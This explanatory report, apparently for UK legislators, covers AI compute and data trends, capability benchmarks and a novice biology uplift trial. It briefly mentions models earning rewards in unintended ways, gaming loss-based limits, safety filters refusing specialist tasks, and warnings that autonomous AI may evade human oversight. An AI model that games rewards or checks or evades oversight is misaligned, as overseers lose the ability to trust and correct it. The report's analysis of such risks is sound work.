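Developers had probably not used up all public text by September 2026, though they may have used up the high-quality text. Nobody outside the companies can say for certain. OpenAI did not publish the size of the training set for GPT-4, nor did Google for Gemini Ultra, its leading model of 2023, so outsiders can only estimate it from computing power. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. If xAI had used all of that computing power to train on text, in the most efficient proportion of text to parameters, the training set would have been about 40 trillion tokens, a tenth of the adjusted stock.

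The same method gives a rough check on the 2028 date. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training a model efficiently on the whole stock would take about 5×10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would reach this level just under three years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, which is again in 2028.

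The other half of Epoch's forecast, that developers would turn to new techniques, has clearer support. One technique is synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training. Some of OpenAI's research spending in 2024 went to generating it. A developer might prefer synthetic data for some purposes even with plenty of human text left, so this spending doesn't show that human text had run out. Synthetic data works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic data alone.

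Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind told the peers that research on synthetic data was under way, but thought such data could also degrade the information environment. When developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones, the text the models produce can become more uniform and less realistic. Villalobos and colleagues found that mixing in human text reduces this problem, but thought the evidence on synthetic data was mixed outside subjects where output is easy to check.

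Language models could supply a very large amount of text. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Paying people to write would be much harder. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, but that this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Epoch concluded that developers would probably find a way round the shortage of training data. Private messages and social media posts could delay it by about a year and a half, but using them would gravely violate people's privacy. More efficient training could help for longer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had put the chance that a lack of data would halt progress at 10%. Neither Epoch's evidence nor its later paper implied that progress would stall in 2026, though a committee might have expected this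 if it had read only the prediction that high-quality text would run out within three years.

### Six orders of magnitude

At the first hearing, Ian Hogarth of the Frontier AI Taskforce said the computing power used for new models might grow by as much as a factor of a million in the decade to 2033, or about fourfold a year.

Hogarth was predicting a slowdown, since the 100-million-fold growth he had described for the previous decade amounts to 6.3-fold a year. The committee's report instead used a government figure of 55-million-fold, which UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024) presented as one of three key figures from the inquiry. That figure amounts to 5.9-fold growth a year, close to the rate Hogarth described.

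Growth in training compute has so far kept up with the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 25 times the 2×10^25 FLOP in the cost example. If the largest models used 2×10^25 FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, training compute grew almost exactly fourfold a year between the two releases. Later models may have used more, but their developers haven't published figures.

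The remaining seven years look harder, mainly because of the cost. A run a million times larger than the one in the example would cost $28 trillion at the same prices. As chips have improved, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued for the whole decade, the cost would fall to about $520 billion. That is more than half of all annual capital spending on AI, which is approaching $1 trillion according to Epoch AI.

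Leading developers have also been increasing their computing power faster than the world total has grown, which they can do only until they hold most of that total. After that, their growth depends on how fast manufacturers can make chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year until late 2026 and 2.5-fold from then on, the increase over the decade would be about 76,000-fold, or nearly five orders of magnitude. That would be consistent with Hogarth's "as much as" six, but a committee planning for the 2030s should probably treat six as the high end.

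### What a legislator can do with these figures

Estimates of training cost, computing power and data are most useful for questions about who can build leading models, and when. Cottier and colleagues expected that only the best-funded organisations would be able to afford to build such models, which matters for competition policy and for any government that wants its own. But if most of the money goes on finding out what works, as it apparently did at OpenAI in 2024, a competitor that learns the answer may be able to reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost.

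Members can also get some warning of larger training runs by tracking data centres, because one that uses a gigawatt of electricity takes about two years to build and is hard to hide. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. Running the whole site for three months at 40% utilisation could supply about 4.7×10^27 FLOP, some nine times as much as Grok 4 used. At $2 an hour for each H100 equivalent, the run would cost $6.5 billion. Nobody outside the company knows whether it will use the site in this way.

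A legislature could also use training compute to decide which models a law should cover. It is a single number that a developer knows roughly before training begins. But a fixed threshold soon covers many more models. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A regulator with enough staff to examine a few models a year would need either a much larger budget or a threshold that rises over time.

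Raising the threshold also has a drawback, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate, with a wide range of uncertainty, that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP this year would need only about 1.6×10^25 in two years. If the law was meant to cover models with a particular dangerous ability, such models would fall below the threshold even if it stayed the same.

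This is one reason why inputs don't predict abilities. Another is that scaling laws, the regularities researchers have found, mostly concern how accurately a model predicts text. More compute and data reduce its average error fairly smoothly, but a small reduction might make no difference to one task and make another possible. The Lords committee likewise wrote that there was no predictable relationship between better inputs and the ability to solve problems. Epoch had warned in January 2023 that doubling the compute did not always bring the same improvement.

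xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. Abilities can improve faster without a matching change in inputs. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Over the same period, Epoch AI estimated that training compute kept growing at a steady fivefold a year. An analyst tracking only compute would have missed the change and would have had to test the models to find it.

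## Measurements of what models can do

To measure what a model can do, testers have to choose the tasks, the scoring rule and the help the model gets, and each choice can change the score.

### From tasks to a score

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave several of them control of a simulated humanoid robot. The company's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted every task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts.

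That result applies to ten tasks in a simulation, and a physical robot might well do worse. A model that had to succeed at the first attempt, without practice, would probably score lower. The new scenes make it harder for a model to pass by repeating exactly what worked before.

Even when a program can check the answers, testers have to decide what counts as a failure. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but safety filters stopped some models from attempting certain tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) published two rankings and thought either could be called the correct one. One counts refusals as failures. The other leaves out the three fields where the filters sometimes intervene, and gives partial credit for very hard tasks. A hospital that wants help with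 biology would care about the refusals, but a member of parliament asking how capable the models are might not.

Time and money also affect scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, as 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Without the times, a reader would see the seven-point improvement but not that the newer model took only about half as long.

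Members also need to know how well people do the same tasks. The Royal Statistical Society pointed out in *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023) that doctors who read medical scans make mistakes. A program that is wrong 10% of the time could therefore be better or worse than the doctors it would assist. The society also warned about the trade-off between missing an illness and worrying healthy patients. If 5 scans in 100 show a tumour, a program that always answers "no tumour" is right 95% of the time but misses every tumour.

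### How much 61 out of 100 proves

Even a well-designed test gives a slightly different result each time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts were independent, like tosses of a biased coin, the standard error of its success rate is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of attempts. With a 61% success rate in 100 attempts, this is √(0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 100), or 4.9 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate should include the true rate in about 95% of such tests. Here, that range is 51% to 71%.

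The attempts may not be independent, though, because a model that has learned to put a box on a shelf will probably manage it in most of the ten scenes, and one that can't grip the box will fail in most of them. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts at each task and ρ is the correlation between them. If the correlation were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7. The 100 attempts would be equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and the range would widen to about 43% to 79%.

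The wider range is right for household and industrial tasks in general, because a different ten tasks might have been easier or harder. The range of 51% to 71% is good enough for new attempts at these same ten tasks.

An analyst could defend this sentence before a committee:

In a simulation published on 25 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks, after practising each task five times. This suggests a success rate of roughly 50% to 70% on those tasks, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform on other tasks or with physical robots.

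This wording is longer than "AI can now control humanoid robots with 61% reliability", but a member can repeat it in a debate without having to correct the record later.

### How benchmarks wear out

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, was for some time the best-known test of programming. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, edits the code, and passes if the edited code passes a set of automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

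A model that remembers a published solution can pass without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind, which inflates its score. Researchers call this contamination. A faulty test lowers scores by failing models that have solved the problem. When both faults are present, a model might pass only by remembering the exact solution the test requires. Among models that solve nearly all the other problems, a lead of two or three points could therefore come from remembering those solutions.

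Automatic tests can also be too lenient. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks in 2025. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review.

In 2023, Bean, Kirk and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute warned the peers in *written evidence (LLM0074)* that models quickly reach top scores on narrow benchmarks, which then overstate their abilities. They added that large models might repeat test answers from their training data. They recommended broad collections of tasks, frequent updates and some deliberately awkward questions.

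Models have since reached near-perfect scores on much harder tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. Scores this high leave almost no room to measure improvement in the next model. GDPx can still measure large improvements, since the best model scored only 12% when SemiAnalysis released the test on 1 November.

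Testers can reduce contamination by writing new tasks after a model's training ends, or by keeping the tasks private. But outsiders can't check private tasks for the kind of faulty tests that OpenAI found. An analyst who uses a private benchmark could show a sample to the committee's specialist adviser.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Because individual benchmarks wear out, nobody can follow progress over several years with only one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many. It relies on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a companion index of mathematics. In a slightly simplified form it is:

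expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known results. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks.

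Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 160 should score 50% on it, and one with a capability of 174 should score 80%. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 120, the two models should score 98% and 99.5%, so that test hardly distinguishes them. Epoch AI's index can keep rising after models score close to 100% on old benchmarks, provided Epoch AI keeps adding hard ones.

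The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 150. A score of 174 doesn't mean a model is 16% better than GPT-5, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. Ten points also may not represent the same amount of progress at every level.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI has given two estimates of the recent pace of progress, 14 and 16.6 points a year. The latest scores fit the higher estimate better, and at that rate the five-point increase amounts to three to four months of progress. Less than a week after the newsletter, Epoch AI reported that the new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

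Analysts should date any figure from the index, because scores can change after a model's release as each new result changes the best fit. Lee had earlier given GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, not 169, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Lee also showed that a model's overall lead may not hold in every area. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software benchmarks, at 164 to 167.

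The index also measures only the skills its tasks test. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared four measures of progress and found an acceleration in three: the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for training. The fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on. There were also few older results for comparison, so the analysis could have missed a change. A committee concerned with social work or diplomacy should not assume that models have improved there as fast as the index has risen.

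The trend for the best model can also differ from the trend at any one company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist separated the ECI results by developer. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Someone who looked only at the leading score might mistake a single change of method, adopted by one company after another, for continuous acceleration.

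### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizon expresses ability in hours of human work, which is easier for members to picture than a score of 174. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt them. Models usually do well on tasks that take people a few minutes and badly on tasks that take days. METR fits a smooth curve to the results, and the length at which the curve passes through 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. One way to write the curve is:

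chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^b)

In January 2026 a METR researcher discussed a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). This means the model has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person that long, though the model itself may take much less time.

It also does not mean that the model is reliable on shorter tasks. If b were 0.6, a model with this horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about half an hour, and would also finish about a fifth of tasks that take a working week. Members should ask for the 80% horizon for work that is hard to check or where mistakes would be serious. The two measures rose together for years, but in early 2026 commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noticed that the measures had begun to diverge.

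METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. For models released in 2024 and 2025, the post's estimate of the doubling time was about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. If this pace had continued for a year after Opus 4.5, the best horizon in late 2026 would be around 50 hours. That is only an extrapolation. Testing it directly would require many tasks that take a skilled person weeks, and METR would have to pay people to do them all. METR wrote in the title of its November 2026 capability update that abilities "are getting harder to measure".

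Critics also object that the measure relies on software tasks. In 2025 METR tried the method on mathematics contests, science questions, computer use, driving and simulated robotics, and judged that the results validated it. The method may therefore work outside software, but a committee can infer little about other fields, such as legal work, from a horizon measured on software tasks.

A long horizon also doesn't guarantee that people will save time. When METR let experienced programmers use early-2025 AI tools on a random selection of their tasks, those tasks took 19% longer, though the programmers thought the tools had made them faster. Models have improved a lot since, so the figure can't be applied to current tools, but the programmers' mistake is a good reason to distrust evidence that consists of users' impressions.

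### Hand-graded work

Another approach is to give models real work and have people judge the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. Graders compared the results with what Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

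Graders can notice faults like these, which an automatic test would usually miss. But hand grading is slow, the standard belongs to one small research organisation, and graders can disagree or prefer a familiar style. Replacing the graders with a model would be cheaper but risky, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

The results show why a committee should not rely on one number. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index, but Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead on Epoch AI's graded work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead on GDPx.

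| Measure | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | What the testers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 | About the same | Results on many benchmarks, combined |
| Epoch AI's own work (Hong) | 82% | 65% | Quality, against what Epoch expects of staff |
| GDPx (Kan and colleagues) | 16.4% | 19.3% | Success on 206 difficult specialist tasks |

The gap on GDPx amounts to only six tasks. If each task were scored pass or fail, each score would have a standard error of nearly three points, so chance could easily explain Astra's lead. The 17-point gap on graded work looks more important, but its reliability depends on the number of tasks and how consistently people graded them. A company that wants research reports should probably give more weight to the graded work than to the index. Neither result would help much in choosing a model for chip design.

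### The proposal for an evaluation centre

In 2023 the Royal Statistical Society proposed a national Centre for AI Evaluation, with an initial £10 million, to improve evaluation methods. It told peers that evaluation was too often a single check before release, that test data did not reflect the variety of real language, and that researchers had no agreed criteria for comparing studies.

The society based its proposal for a new centre on an example from the National Health Service (NHS). In the early 1990s, according to the submission, there were many medical trials but no clear centre of expertise in judging their results. The NHS set up its Health Technology Assessment programme in 1993 to study the costs, effectiveness and wider effects of treatments, and the society considered it a massive success. The new centre would have done similarly practical work, such as helping public bodies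 decide whether to use a particular AI system.

This was a different job from testing the most advanced models for serious dangers. The society welcomed the government taskforce's priority access to models but thought it would not be enough, because more and more businesses would need an agreed way to judge AI products. The comparison with medicine is limited because a developer may replace a model before a long trial ends, while a drug stays the same throughout. The submission also gave no breakdown of the £10 million. But the sum was small compared with the £250 million it requested for open-source software, computing power and data, and a committee could have supported the centre without accepting any forecast about AI.

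### Progress in predicting text

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, so testers don't have to choose tasks. They take text that the developer kept out of training, record the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss is better: a model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and one that gave 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which puts the same measure on another scale.

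OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own loss figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

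Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which analyses these figures for 13 models. It fits two straight lines to the losses, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take over three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the later one.

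One reason to be careful with this result is that the test used only a small amount of text, all from OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the graph was an artefact of the measurement. Ord also pointed out that developers now train their models on more code, which would lower loss on a code test even if the models had improved less elsewhere. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, had avoided comparing models this way for a similar reason. Their models had learned from different data, so they used ten simple benchmarks instead.

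Loss depends heavily on the test text. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic measured several openly available models in bits per byte, a version of loss that removes the effect of how each model divides text into tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 0.202 on code, 0.404 on research papers and 0.678 on mathematical reasoning. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was almost level with it on code and research papers but clearly better on mathematical reasoning, at 0.619. An analyst could make either model look stronger by choosing the test text.

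However, the focus on code may not matter much. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured open models' loss on code, web pages and a mixture of other text. The results were strongly correlated, and the choice of text hardly affected the main conclusion.

Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then caught up quickly by applying two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If so, part of the fall in loss was a delayed improvement, and progress could slow again once OpenAI had used up the backlog. There are too few models since the break to rule this out.

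Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes models useful. It describes a model after pre-training but before reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

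METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how much they benefit from writing more before they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site. This could explain why OpenAI's loss data break their earlier trend while the ECI and METR's own index do not. METR had reviewed this idea less thoroughly than its usual research.

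### Should perplexity set a limit on AI?

Pachocki wanted developers to publish their figures and also to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea of common limits and called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while.

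A limit on training compute weakens as training becomes more efficient. A limit on loss would account for these efficiency gains, because loss measures how well a model predicts text. Developers can also measure loss before they spend anything on the later stages of training.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But Kaplan argued that, as the basis for a limit, loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, since a model can learn to earn rewards in ways its developer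 did not intend. Lorica noted that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Ivanov estimated how large the gap in such a limit might be, using 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress (95% range 35% to 75%) would have continued under a fixed limit. Ivanov was unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models. The true figure could be higher, because a limit would give companies a strong reason to put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

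Gaming is a serious problem because a model can have a very high loss and still be very capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on test text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability, but it could be excellent at everything else. A company would probably do something less obvious. An outside tester could make gaming harder by choosing new text after training and looking for strange gaps in the predictions, but would need access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

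Setting the loss limit would be difficult even if every company reported honestly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted. A limit of 0.70 might prevent a dangerous ability or come too late. It would also mean different things at different companies, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Before a legislature could use such a limit, somebody would have to measure the companies' models on the same text, in bits per byte, and compare the results with tests of what the finished models can do.

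## Evidence about dangerous capabilities and behaviour

A model can pass a test of a dangerous skill without harming anybody. An analyst who uses the test result to support a claim about harm has to argue for several further steps, and technical measurements support only some of them.

### From a test result to harm

The claim that a model could help a small group kill many people with a biological weapon depends on several conditions. The model must be able to do the relevant work, and its answers must help people in a real laboratory. Someone must want to carry out such an attack and try it. The defences must then fail, and the attack must cause harm on the scale claimed.

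| Step | Useful evidence | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task in a test | Scores on questions and simulated tasks | Technical analysts |
| It helps a real person | A comparison of people with and without the model | Technical analysts, with specialists in the field |
| Somebody would try | Intelligence about the aims and resources of particular groups | Security services and police |
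| Defences fail | Attempts to get past a model's safeguards; exercises that test other defences | Technical analysts for the model; security and health specialists for the rest |
| Serious harm follows | Simulations of an outbreak or a power failure | Epidemiologists, engineers and emergency planners |

The second step is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than with the other resources they have. A model might answer hard questions about virology and still provide little uplift, because a novice may not know what to ask or may lack the practical skill to carry out the instructions.

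A rough calculation shows how the steps combine:

successful attacks per year = attempts × chance of success × share that outside defences miss

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 groups a year attempt an attack, that 1% would succeed without a model, and that outside defences stop 90% of those. That gives 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. A model that doubled the chance of success would make it one every 25 years. If the model also made an attack look feasible enough for 100 groups to try, it would be one every five years. In this example, the number of attempts matters more than the uplift, and technical analysts know much less about the number of attempts.

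Security services know more, but they publish little. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. Interest in biological weapons is some evidence for the third step, but it falls far short of an attempt.

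The argument is different when an agent causes harm on its own initiative, because no person has to intend the harm. Analysts have to find out whether the model would take the harmful action without being asked, which they can test directly. The defences include the restrictions operators have placed on the model.

### The Lords' judgement in 2024

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged that a catastrophe, which it defined as over 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in damage, was not likely within three years. However, it could not rule one out, especially as the next generation of models arrived. It also found no agreed warning indicators for such a catastrophe, and called this an "intelligence blind spot" that needed immediate attention. The committee considered concerns about existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life, "exaggerated"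 and said they should not distract ministers from more immediate priorities.

The peers thought the most immediate danger was that models would make existing crimes easier and cheaper, including cyber attacks, terrorism and the production of child abuse images. They added that models might later lead to new kinds of risk, citing Ian Hogarth of the government's taskforce, Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute, and written evidence from the institute and the science department. No catastrophe of this kind had happened, so the committee had to rely on expert opinion.

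UK Parliament's transcript of one hearing records Baroness Stowell asking Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of the model developer Cohere, to describe the debate between limited and existential risk. An accident or attack that killed 1,000 people would fall between the two, and the committee's report was right to treat it separately.

The peers called existential concerns exaggerated, but still wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. They wrote that relying on a few companies' voluntary commitments would be naive, but also thought the government had moved too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes safety. These positions are compatible, since an unlikely disaster can justify some tests without taking up most of a government's attention.

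No catastrophe of the size they defined had occurred by December 2026, about two months before the three-year period ended. This supports the forecast only weakly, because someone who had put the chance at 20% would also have considered one unlikely.

Later evidence gives more support to the point about warning indicators. In November 2026 the Commons committee still listed the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds as the first of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

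The word "exaggerated" now looks less justified. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked ministers about a warning from the head of MI5 that autonomous AI systems "may evade human oversight and control" (Hansard, 2026). MI5 described this as a potential future risk, so the warning does not prove a threat to humanity, but it shows that concern about losing control of AI had spread well beyond the people the peers might have suspected of exaggerating.

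Models have also become much better at some dangerous tasks. In September 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that, according to AISI's tests, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). That is more than fivefold growth a year, and the most recent models had substantially exceeded the trend. These results concern only the first step of the chain. Rough noted in October 2026 that researchers still disagreed about how likely the harms themselves were.

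### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on the second step for biology comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial tested whether language models helped people with minimal laboratory experience do work similar to making a virus from its genetic sequence. It was run from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

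The study lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models. Everybody first received four hours of training in using the models.

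Participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not choose the most striking comparison afterwards. This outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

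Very few people in either group managed all three.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

A P value of 0.025 means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in their favour in 2.5% of trials. This is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but the researchers compared several tasks in two sets of participants, which made it more likely that at least one comparison would produce such a result by chance. The gap among all participants narrowly missed the threshold.

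Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that access helped at all was about 86%. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

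Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models gave good step-by-step guidance for growing cells but often made mistakes about the sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

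The main result is often called a null result because it was not statistically significant, but the models may still have had an effect. If 6.6% of people would succeed without a model, the interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is consistent with anything from about 1.6% to 17% succeeding with one. At the top of that range, 11 more people in every 100 would complete the core tasks.

With so few successes, a handful of participants can change the result. If two more people in the group with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and the models would have appeared slightly helpful.

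If the true success rate were 6.6% without models and twice that with them, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about 30% of the time, using the same statistical test and the usual 5% threshold. To have an 80% chance of finding one, the models would have had to raise the success rate to about 22%, more than three times the rate without them. To detect a doubling that reliably, the researchers would have needed about 560 participants.

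The trial is therefore strong evidence against a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase in the number of novices who could complete the work, but weak evidence against a doubling. A member could fairly say that models available in mid-2025 did not make this work easy for beginners, but not that researchers had proved the models gave no help.

### Why the result may not apply to later models

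The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and developers have since released much more capable models. Higher scores on general benchmarks don't prove that these models would help more in a laboratory. But if wrong answers about DNA held participants back, a model that made fewer such mistakes could produce a different result, even with equally inexperienced users.

Users may also become more skilled, since people who have worked with models for years will probably get more out of them than people with four hours' training. A real attacker might also have more than eight weeks, some scientific education and colleagues to ask, although an attacker with those advantages might need a model less.

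Other features of the trial could have made the models look more dangerous than they were in practice. The researchers used versions without the developers' safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. They also supplied an equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to obtain. These choices make sense in a study of uplift, but the result doesn't measure the chance of an attack.

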